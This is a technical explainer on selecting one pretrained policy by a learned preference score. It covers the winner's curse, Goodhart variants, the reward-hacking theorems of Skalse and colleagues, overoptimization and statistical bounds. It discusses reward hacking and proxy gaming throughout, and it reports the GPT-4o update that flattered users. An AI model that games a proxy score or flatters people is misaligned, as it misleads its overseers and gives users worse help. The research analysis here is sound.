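# Choosing the best of a fixed family of pretrained policies by learned preferences: how selection overfits, and how it compares with latent search and fine-tuning

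## The task: picking one policy from a pretrained family by a learned score

Policy selection means using a score to choose one policy from a fixed set of already trained ones. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps a situation to a probability distribution over actions. A robot arm's policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs motor commands. A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. The developer scores each policy in the set without training it further, then deploys the highest-scoring one for all later inputs.

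The hard part of picking a policy is getting the score. In reinforcement learning, which trains policies by reward, a policy's value is the average total reward it collects per episode. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) ranks policies by this value. For many tasks, though, nobody can write down the reward. People recognise a good backflip or a helpful answer when they see one, but few could specify either as a formula. So developers show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and learn a score from the answers.

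### From comparisons to a score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned a score from human comparisons for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each judgement took three to five seconds. The team asked for comparisons instead of ratings out of ten because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

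A single comparison only orders two items. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns many of them into scores. It gives every item a score s and sets the probability that A beats B to the logistic function of the score difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

With equal scores, A wins half the time. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Elo ratings in chess also predict the winner from a gap in points. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. Comparing a score with a measured value requires putting both on a common scale first.

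Christiano and colleagues train a neural network to output a score for any clip. For each recorded comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen clip one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training reduces the sum of these losses over all comparisons. The result is a preference model, which many authors call a reward model. The team also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

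The same method works for text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, yielding 6 to 36 pairs. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The preference models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data, and 70% accurate for other labelers. Any score fitted to a finite set of such judgements will contain errors.

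Bradley–Terry scores can be fitted without a neural network. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues trained several racing agents, had a vision-language model (one that takes in video as well as text) choose between the agents in every pair, fitted one Bradley–Terry score per agent and kept the top scorer for the next round. The preferences can also come from people. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, describes RoboArena, which ranks fixed policies using human preferences from double-blind comparisons. Such rankings cover only the policies that were compared, whereas a preference model can score behaviour no judge has seen. Each score takes very little compute, so the model can be used to search through thousands of candidates. However, the model is extrapolating when it scores unfamiliar behaviour, and this causes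 many of the problems with such a search.

### What a fixed family looks like

The simplest family is a list of policies, such as the checkpoints from one training run. Each checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at some point during training, and developers have to choose which one to deploy. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) studies this choice for robot policies and defines a checkpoint's quality as the share of episodes in which the robot completes its task. Measuring that share for every checkpoint takes a lot of robot time, and a bad checkpoint can be unsafe to run, so developers use scores that need less robot time.

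The policies in a list can differ in other ways, including in the text placed before the prompt. The InstructGPT team used its preference model as a selector several times. It picked the final version of its supervised model, which was trained on human demonstrations, by preference-model score on validation prompts, and picked checkpoints of two comparison models by the same score. It also used the score to pick an introductory text to put before every prompt given to GPT-3. Two authors each spent an hour looking for their two best texts, and the team picked the one that led GPT-3 to the highest score.

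A family can also be continuous. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) work with a network that takes a latent vector z, a list of numbers, along with its observations. Each z gives a different policy π_z without changing the network's weights, so one z might make a simulated humanoid crouch and another make it run. The family is infinite, but in practice z has hundreds of components while the network has millions of weights, so the family is far smaller than the set of all policies the network could be trained to follow.

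In the last form, the family is the huge set of responses a language model could give to one prompt, each with some probability. Each prompt therefore has its own family. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines best-of-n sampling on this family as drawing n independent responses to the prompt, scoring each, and returning the one with the highest score.

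### Choosing once or choosing for every prompt

Selecting a checkpoint from a list is the same operation as selecting the best of n sampled responses. In both cases, each of the n candidates has a score with some error in it, and the developer takes the candidate with the highest score. If the candidate policies also differ by chance, for example because they come from training runs that differ only in their random seed, then policy selection is best-of-n with whole policies as the samples. The statistics of the maximum of noisy scores apply to both.

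Policy selection chooses one policy for all later inputs, and can average each candidate's score over many prompts or episodes before choosing. Best-of-n sampling chooses a new response for each prompt, using one score per response. If the preference model's error on a single response is random and independent from prompt to prompt, averaging over 400 prompts shrinks it to a twentieth of its size (the square root of 400 is 20). Best-of-n sampling gets no such reduction because it doesn't average scores across prompts.

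Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove an error that goes in the same direction on every prompt. If a preference model overrates long answers, a policy that always writes long answers keeps its unearned advantage whether it is tested on 400 prompts or 40,000. So the errors that affect policy selection are mostly systematic, plus whatever noise remains when the test set is small.

With a perfect score, taking the best of several policies' responses to each prompt never does worse on average than committing to one of those policies, and no single policy is likely to be the best at everything. But the system must then generate and score n responses every time anyone uses it, whereas policy selection does its scoring only once.

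### Why the top scorer may not be the best

The developer maximizes the proxy score, which is the score the preference model gives. The true value is the one people would assign if they had full evidence. Since nobody can collect full evidence for thousands of candidates, some experiments use a substitute for the true value. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels, so they could compute both the proxy score and the gold score for any response.

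Here is a made-up family of five policies, with both quantities on one scale.

| Policy | True value | Proxy score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 59 | −3 |
| B | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| C | 66 | 73 | +7 |
| D | 55 | 56 | +1 |
| E | 64 | 61 | −3 |

The errors add up to zero, so the score is right on average across the family. The developer still ships C, which has a proxy score of 73 but a true value of 66, and passes over B, which has a true value of 70. C's overstatement, the winner's proxy score minus its true value, is 7. A policy picked at random would have been worth 63.4 on average, so selection gained 2.6 points rather than the 9.6 implied by the proxy scores.

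This is an old problem in the study of auctions and management decisions. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists several names for it, including the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and post-decision surprise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that choosing and evaluating on the same data favours candidates whose errors happen to be positive, even when the errors have mean zero. Such an error is more likely to occur when there are more candidates.

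Real families behave much like the made-up one. Kim and colleagues ranked sets of 12 checkpoints on simulated manipulation tasks, where guessing would find the best checkpoint about 8% of the time. Average loss on held-out demonstrations, a common criterion, ranked the best checkpoint first in 31% of cases. Plain squared error on the predicted actions never did. Their own score, designed to give less weight to deviations a robot can recover from, did so in 44%. None of these scores comes from human preferences, but each is a proxy for a policy's actual performance, which is harder to measure.

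Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied checkpoint selection for language models in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In the median training run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. On mathematics tasks, they picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on roughly 300 validation examples and tested it on new questions. It beat the last checkpoint of the run by 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35, so a validation set of that size was not enough to exploit much of the spread between checkpoints.

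Selecting a policy by preferences can go wrong even when there are only two to choose from. In April 2025 OpenAI was deciding whether to replace the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations generally looked good and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company went with the users' signals. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began rolling it back within days. The preferences came from real users but did not measure what OpenAI wanted to know.

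### Goodhart's law

The general name for this family of failures comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody leans on it for control. The popular version runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms:

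- **Regressional:** selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in the proxy, so the winner's true value tends to fall short of its score.
- **Extremal:** very high proxy scores occur in unusual conditions, where the relation between proxy and goal that held in ordinary cases may no longer hold.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy producing the goal, so an intervention that raises the proxy can leave the goal where it was.
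- **Adversarial:** another agent with aims of its own exploits the fact that somebody is selecting on the proxy.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to show how the kinds of failure differ for preference models. The failure is extremal if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons but stop being better at some length beyond those in the training data. It is causal if informative answers merely happen to be long, so that padding an answer adds length but no quality.

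The distinction matters in practice because the regressional kind alone is fairly harmless. If the proxy is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then searching harder for a high proxy score still raises the true value on average, though by less than the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues found that the true value rose and then fell as they searched harder, which this model cannot produce, and they attributed most of the fall to the extremal kind. Overoptimization is the stage of a search at which the proxy score still rises while the true value stalls or falls.

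The distribution of the error also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the goal plus an error term. Goodhart's law has only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge true values. Among the top scorers, a higher score then goes with a lower true value.

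### How far a search has moved

To say how hard somebody searched, it helps to measure how far the resulting policy has moved from where it began. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and a reference policy ρ, both giving probabilities to responses y, it is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / ρ(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses. In words: take the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to give a response than the reference was, and average over the new policy's own responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy sometimes gives a response that the reference would never give, the divergence is infinite.

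Beirami and colleagues give an example in which a model has only two possible responses, one good and one bad, each with probability one half, and the good one always scores higher. Best-of-n returns the bad response only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With n = 2, the good response therefore has probability 3/4, and the divergence from the original model is 0.75 · ln(1.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.5), or about 0.13 nats. With n = 4, the good response has probability 15/16 and the divergence is about 0.46 nats. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the divergence between always giving the good response and giving it half the time, as the original model does.

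The number of candidates, the KL divergence and the gain in proxy score can each measure search strength. Three search methods differ in what they change. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged and picks among its responses to each prompt. Latent search keeps the weights frozen and adjusts only the latent vector, so every policy it tries belongs to the family. Gradient fine-tuning changes the weights to raise the proxy score, and the resulting policy may lie outside the family.

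A developer with a family of pretrained policies and a preference model needs to know how much the winner's score overstates its value as the family grows, and how far selection, latent search and fine-tuning can each raise the score before true value starts to fall. It is unclear at the outset whether staying inside a fixed family protects against overoptimization or only limits the possible gain. The developer must also decide when to stop searching, how much to discount a score based on little evidence, and how many new human comparisons are needed to tell whether the winner is better than the policy it would replace.

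## Building the family: what a fixed set of policies rules out

A policy selected from a fixed family is one of the candidates, so its true value lies between those of the worst and the best, however bad the preference model is. In the made-up family of policies A to E, that range is 55 to 70. If every candidate has passed a safety test, the selected policy has too. Fine-tuning can produce a policy outside the family, so it gives no such assurance.

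Within those limits, selection misses the best policy when a worse one scores at least as high. Whether that can happen depends on both the score and the policies in the family.

### Reversed pairs

Skalse and colleagues made this precise. Write J₁(π) for the value of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its value under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a family if it contains policies π and π′ with

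J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the two policies rank in opposite orders under the true reward and the proxy. If the family contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on it. Ties don't count as reversals, so a proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable, though useless. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial, and they call two rewards equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order, ties included.

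Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic.

| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 |

If the family contains only the first three policies, the proxy doesn't reverse any pair, but it ties the attic policy with the one that cleans everything. A developer who breaks the tie with a coin flip has a 50% chance of deploying a robot that leaves two rooms dirty, so an unhackable proxy can still lead to a poor choice.

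Adding the fourth policy creates a reversal. "Bedroom and kitchen" has a true reward of 2 and "attic" has a true reward of 1, but the proxy gives them 0 and 1. The robot has eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms, and of the 28 pairs they form, this is the only one the proxy reverses. The reversal does no harm in the family of four, where the attic policy and the all-rooms policy still share the top proxy score. But if nobody had trained a policy that cleans all three rooms, the developer would pick the attic policy over the bedroom and kitchen policy, which has twice the true reward.

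A slightly better proxy, which counts the attic and the bedroom, reverses none of the 28 pairs, because the one room it ignores never outweighs a room it counts. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a proxy may omit details as long as the omitted ones together matter less than any single detail it includes. Rounding can also cause reversals. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy of one point per room is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) to cleaning the kitchen.

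### Why a continuous region of policies contains reversals

The two-room proxy stops being safe once the robot may act at random. A policy that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing earns 0.1 points a day under both rewards. A policy that cleans only the kitchen earns 1 point a day under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

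Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes the example. Suppose a set of policies contains an open region, meaning it includes some policy and every policy that can be reached by small enough changes to that policy's action probabilities. Then two nontrivial rewards are unhackable on that set only if they are equivalent. So any nontrivial proxy that doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does will reverse the order of at least one pair.

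The proof depends on the fact that value is linear in what a policy does. Let F^π(s, a) be the policy's discounted visit count, which is how often it takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Then

J(π) = Σ F^π(s, a) · R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and policies with equal true value lie on a flat surface. So do policies with equal proxy value. If the two surfaces through some point cross at an angle, they cut the space around it into four wedges, and in one of these the true value is lower and the proxy value higher than at the point itself. A family that contains every nearby policy contains one from that wedge. The only escape is for the surfaces to coincide, and by linearity the two rewards then agree about every pair, unless they disagree about every pair.

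Keeping only good policies doesn't help, because the set of all policies within some margin of the best possible value still contains an open region. So does the set of all nearly deterministic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) proves the same theorem another way and extends it to errors in a simulator. On any set that contains an open region, a simulator ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, unless it ranks them all as reality does or gives them all the same value. This matters to developers who run their candidates in simulation before scoring them.

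### What a finite list allows

The gaps between policies in a finite set leave some room for error in the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that any true reward and any finite set of policies have a nontrivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite. Every strict preference must reverse during this change, and two policies must tie before their order can reverse. At the first tie, the changed reward ties at least one pair of policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it has not reversed any pair.

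Bhamidipaty and colleagues showed that the theorem as first published needs an added condition, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, every difference in value between policies is a multiple of the same number, so a proxy that ties any two policies ties them all and is trivial. The simplest case is a family of two policies, which a proxy can only rank correctly, backwards or as equal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider the oversight minor, and the visit counts of three or more separately trained networks are very unlikely to lie on one line.

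The existence of a safe proxy doesn't show that the learned one is safe. The proof constructs the safe proxy from the true reward, which the developer doesn't have. That proxy is also safe because it gives some policies tied scores. Skalse and colleagues worked through an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies and so six pairs of policies. In each ordering that some reward can produce, only two of the six pairs can be made to tie without changing the rest of the order. A neural network that outputs decimal numbers will almost never give two policies exactly the same score. If neither the proxy nor the true reward has ties, the proxy is unhackable only when it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. For ten policies, that is one ranking out of 3,628,800.

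Proving that a particular learned reward is safe takes strong assumptions even for a tiny family. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a hand-written reward and learn a correction to it. In each round they train a policy on the current reward, collect comparisons of its behaviour with a reference policy's, and update the correction. They prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, the learned and true rewards are unhackable on the set containing only that policy and the reference. The proof assumes that the judge compares every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other and never makes a mistake. Human labelers often disagree with one another, so they can't meet that standard.

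### How much one reversal matters

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if their values barely differ and a search is unlikely to find them. The definition also treats a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value the same as the reverse, which is usually more worrying. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They suggest ignoring reversals when the true values differ by less than some margin, or counting how many pairs the proxy misorders.

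They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. In support of this, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated small random environments, paired true rewards with proxies at various distances from them, and optimized each proxy increasingly hard. By Theorem 1, almost all of these proxies were hackable, but the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments.

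When a developer selects from a list, which pairs the score reverses matters more than how many. The score for policies A to E orders nine of the ten pairs correctly but reverses B and C, the two best policies, so the developer loses 4 points. If it had reversed A and D instead, the developer would have lost nothing. A family of N policies has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, but the best policy wins as long as the score correctly orders the N − 1 pairs that include it.

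Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the definition too restrictive and propose a different one. Their proxy only has to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy encounters, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields a policy with a lower true value than the base policy. If the developer already runs policy E, worth 64, replacing it with C, worth 66, isn't hacking, but replacing B with C is. This definition is closer to what a developer needs to know before a launch, though it ignores the value lost by passing over B. Correlation on the base policy's behaviour is also weak protection. In all five environments they tested, the proxy met their condition, yet unrestrained training on it produced a policy worse than the base policy.

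### Families indexed by a latent vector

A family with one policy for each latent vector z is infinite, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover it. Theorem 1 usually doesn't either, because the family contains no open region of the space of policies. For example, in an environment with 1,000 states and five actions, a policy has 4,000 free probabilities, but the policies given by a latent vector with 200 components span a surface of at most 200 dimensions.

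Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy can reverse the true ranking of two policies in some of these in-between families but not in others. For example, suppose three policies have true values A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, and a proxy scores them A = 2, B = 1 and C = 1. One family contains A and every mixture of B and C, where a mixture follows B in some episodes and C in the others. The proxy gives every mixture a score of 1 and A a score of 2, so it reverses no pair. A second family contains B and every mixture of A and C. A policy that follows A in 20% of episodes and C in the rest has a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 1.2. B has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1, so the proxy reverses this pair.

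Real latent families probably resemble the second case. At any z, the true value and the proxy score each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If z has two or more components and these directions differ, some small change to z raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this argument for open sets of policies, and it also applies to latent vectors as long as both values vary smoothly with z. With hundreds of components, the two directions are very unlikely to coincide everywhere. A latent family therefore lacks the gaps that let a finite list tolerate some error.

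A developer can restore the gaps between policies by drawing, say, 50 latent vectors and choosing only among those. The developer can then test each of the 50 policies for safety, but the best of them is probably worse than the best policy in the whole latent family.

### How large and how varied to make the family

No selection method can do better than the best candidate. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a set of policies pretrained with different settings, each of which can be fine-tuned further, and compares a selection procedure with the policy one would choose if every policy's value were known. The shortfall in value is called regret, which is 70 − 66 = 4 for policies A to E.

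Adding a policy to the family never lowers the ceiling, but it can lower the value of the winner. Suppose the developer adds a policy F with a true value of 58 and a proxy score of 75. The ceiling stays at 70, but the winner's value drops from 66 to 58. If F instead has a true value of 80 and a proxy score of 72, the ceiling rises to 80, but the developer still deploys C.

The ceiling also rises more slowly as the family grows. If true values are normally distributed across candidates, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A larger family has more candidates that a scoring error could lift above the best one, and the winner's score overstates its true value by more.

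Variety involves a similar trade-off. Ma and colleagues get it by training each racing agent on a different reward function, which makes it likelier that at least one drives well. But the score has a harder job when policies behave very differently, and a result of Karwowski and colleagues shows by how much. They treat the true and proxy rewards as arrows in the space of visit counts and suppose that the angle between them is at most θ. If policy B has the higher proxy score, the developer can be sure that B is at least as good as A exactly when

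(J₂(B) − J₂(A)) / ‖F^B − F^A‖ ≥ sin θ · ‖R₂‖.

The denominator is the distance between the two policies' visit counts, and ‖R₂‖ is the length of the proxy arrow, excluding any part that doesn't affect rankings. With θ = 30° and an arrow of length 1, B's lead must be at least half the distance. A tiny lead is enough for two checkpoints saved minutes apart, because they behave almost identically, but two agents trained on different rewards may need a large one. Nobody knows θ for a preference model in advance, but Karwowski and colleagues note that it can be estimated from expert judgements.

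Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured both sides of the trade-off on simulated robots. Their planner draws 256 variations on a plan, scores them and executes a weighted average, and harder search puts more of the weight on the top scorers. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, harder search raised the true return from 884 to 980 when the planner scored plans by the true reward. With a score learned from crowdworkers' comparisons, it cut the true return from 480 to 262, below the 412 achieved by the policy that supplied the starting plan. They also tested executing only the top-scoring of N candidates, using a score learned from 500 simulated comparisons. From N = 16 upwards, this did worse than executing a random candidate.

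A better score can make a larger family safer, but it doesn't always. On a drawer-opening task, harder search lowered the return from 707 to 504 with 500 simulated comparisons, but raised it from 899 to 948 with 2,000. On a plate-sliding task, harder search lowered the return from 977 to 319 even with 2,000 comparisons.

*Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a learned value function scores candidate actions during training. On a simulated walker, performance fell steadily from 5,321 with 4 candidates to 4,658 with 32. On the harder of two kitchen tasks, it rose from 2.50 with 4 candidates to 2.90 with 16, then dropped to 1.96 with 32. The candidates in both studies are actions or short plans, which don't benefit from averaging scores over many episodes, so a family of whole policies can probably grow larger before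 performance drops.

When the selected policy performs poorly, the family may contain nothing better, or the selection may have missed a better policy, and the remedies differ. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) points to evidence that a latent family can contain strong policies while the usual way of choosing z returns one far from the best. In that case, more pretraining would be the wrong fix. A developer can check by measuring the true performance of a few candidates that scored below the selected policy. If one of them does clearly better, the family is good enough and the score ranked its policies incorrectly.

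## Scoring the family: how the winner's overstatement grows with family size

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated how far the winning score overstates the winner's true value when all the options are equally good. With three such options and unbiased errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score is 0.85 points too high on average.

The overstatement is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the winner then tends to depend more on true value and less on scoring error. If neighbouring options differ by one point in true value, the overstatement averages 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. At a spacing of two points it averages 0.21, and at three points 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original gave 0.22 for a spacing of one point because of a mistake in the simulation.

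### The formula for a family of N policies

Nobody knows the true values in a real family, so it helps to treat them as random too. Suppose they are normally distributed around the family's mean with variance s², and each score adds an independent normal error with mean zero and variance e². The scores then have variance s² + e².

Let k(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. k(N) is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000. The top score in a family of N is therefore, on average, k(N) · √(s² + e²) above the family's mean.

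Part of that lead is real. If s and e are equal, a score two points above the mean is as likely to owe its lead to the true value as to the error, so one should expect one point from each. In general the two parts share the lead in proportion to their variances, and a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of it is real. Measured from the family's mean, the winner has on average

- a score of k(N) · √(s² + e²),
- a true value of k(N) · s² / √(s² + e²),
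- an overstatement of k(N) · e² / √(s² + e²).

With s = e = 1, half of the lead is real whatever the size of the family.

| Policies scored | k(N) | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement | True value of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Going from 4 policies to 1,000 triples the overstatement, but it also triples the true gain. The winner captures the same share of the available gain at every family size. This share equals the correlation between score and true value, s/√(s² + e²), which is about 71% here. With other kinds of error, the winner's true value can fall as the number of candidates grows, as happens in some best-of-n experiments.

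A less accurate score makes the winner's overstatement much larger. With e = 2 and s = 1, the winner among 1,000 policies scores 7.25 above the mean, of which 1.45 is real and 5.80 is error.

For large N, k(N) grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N). Going from 1,000 policies to a million raises it only from 3.24 to about 4.9. The approximation is poor for small families. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that for four candidates it gives 1.67, when the correct value is 1.03. They also note that the formula for the real part of the lead is the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage passes to their offspring.

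A developer might compare the winner's score with the winner's own true value or with the true value of the best policy in the family. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, show that the two comparisons differ by the regret. For the made-up policies A to E, C's score is 7 points above its own true value but only 3 above B's, so the regret is 4. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a correction can make the forecast for C more accurate without changing which policy the developer deploys.

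### Errors that all candidates share

An error that raises every score by the same amount, as when the test prompts happen to be easy, makes all the policies look better than they are but doesn't change their ranking. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove that adding a constant to every candidate's running total doesn't change the bias from selection. So e² in the formula should include only the part of the error that differs between candidates.

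This is a good reason to score every policy on the same prompts. Most of the error from the random choice of prompts is then shared by all the policies, whereas separate prompts for each policy would favor some of them by chance. The shared error still matters if the developer compares the winner with an outside score, such as an older model's score on different prompts.

Candidates' errors can also be correlated. If the correlation between every pair is 0.75, only a quarter of the error variance differs between candidates, so the relevant e is half as large. Checkpoints from one training run probably have highly correlated errors, since they answer most prompts the same way. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) uses such similarity to explain why heavily reused test sets stay informative longer than the standard bounds suggest. But similar policies also differ less in true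 value, so s shrinks along with e and there is less to gain by choosing among them.

### Sampling error and systematic error

The remaining error combines sampling error, which shrinks as the developer tests each policy on more episodes, with the preference model's systematic error, which doesn't. If a single episode's score has noise variance v, and the systematic errors vary across candidates with variance b², then testing each policy on m episodes gives

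e² = b² + v/m.

Suppose a family has 1,000 policies, with s = 1, b = 0.5, and noise on each episode with a standard deviation of 10. With 25 episodes per policy, the winner's score is on average 6.0 points too high. The overstatement falls to 2.7 with 100 episodes per policy and to 0.75 with 10,000. More episodes cannot reduce it below 0.72.

When there is no systematic error, the formula also shows how quickly extra episodes reduce the overstatement. If the noise is much larger than the true differences between policies, the overstatement is roughly k(N) · e and is proportional to 1/√m, so four times as many episodes halve it. Once the noise is small compared with the true differences, the overstatement is roughly k(N) · e²/s and is proportional to 1/m, so four times as many episodes cut it to a quarter.

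A low error on held-out data doesn't rule out a large systematic overstatement. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* simulates assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment rule can raise employment above the level of random assignment. It fits a model to past outcomes, then uses the model's predictions both to choose assignments and to evaluate them. The predicted gain in employment is around 60%, though the true gain is zero.

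The usual defence is to split the data, choose the winner with a model trained on one half, and evaluate it with a model trained on the other. That works if each model is unbiased. But machine-learning methods typically pull predictions towards a default where they have little data, so models trained on different halves can make the same mistakes. The researchers construct examples in which the false gain is arbitrarily large even though the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data. A developer who checks the winner with a second preference model runs the same risk, because two models trained on the same labelers' judgements may both overrate long answers.

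Their argument doesn't apply when the developer tries each of a finite number of options on everyone and measures the average outcome. A robotics team is in that position if it counts successful episodes for each checkpoint, but not if it scores the episodes with a preference model. For the team that counts successes, running more episodes will remove the overstatement.

### A guarantee for every policy at once

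The formula gives an average and assumes normal distributions. A developer may prefer a worst-case guarantee. Suppose every episode gets a score between 0 and 1, and call a policy's average over unlimited episodes its long-run score. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, the chance that a policy's average over m independent episodes is off by more than t is at most 2 · exp(−2mt²). With N policies, the chance that at least one average is off by more than t is at most N times that. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls this step the union-bound argument. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for t gives

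t = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2m)).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, all N averages lie within t of their long-run scores, including the winner's. With 1,000 episodes per policy and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.04 for a single policy, 0.07 for 1,000 policies and 0.09 for a million. When the guarantee holds, the winner's long-run score is at most 2t below the best in the family, since the winner's average may be t too high and the best policy's average t too low.

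The developer can set different margins for different policies. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives a version in which each policy gets a weight before scoring starts, the weights add up to 1, and ln(1/weight) replaces ln N. If the policy already in use gets half the weight and 999 newcomers share the rest equally, its margin shrinks from 0.073 to 0.047, while each newcomer's margin grows only to 0.075.

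The guarantee holds only if the developer fixes the family before seeing any scores, because policies built in response to earlier results on the same episodes are not independent of those episodes. The guarantee also covers only sampling error, so it puts the winner's average close to its long-run proxy score, but that score can still be far from the winner's true value.

### How far selection can move behaviour

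The logarithm of N also limits how far selection can move the deployed behaviour. As the reference, take a policy that draws one family member at random at the start and keeps it for all later inputs. Write π for the selected policy and ρ for the reference. For any series of responses y, the reference has a 1/N chance of having drawn π, so ρ(y) is at least π(y)/N. The ratio π(y)/ρ(y) can therefore never exceed N, its logarithm can never exceed ln N, and

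KL(π ‖ ρ) ≤ ln N.

The divergence is at most ln N, which is 2.3 nats for 10 policies, 6.9 for 1,000 and 13.8 for a million. It reaches ln N only if the selected policy never behaves like any other member of the family, and it is zero if all the members behave identically. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a matching result for the choice itself, showing that picking one of M checkpoints for certain is exactly ln M nats from picking one uniformly at random.

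The limit covers the whole deployment, regardless of the number of prompts, because the reference draws one policy and uses it for every prompt. If the reference instead drew a new policy from the family for each prompt, the divergence could grow by up to ln N per prompt.

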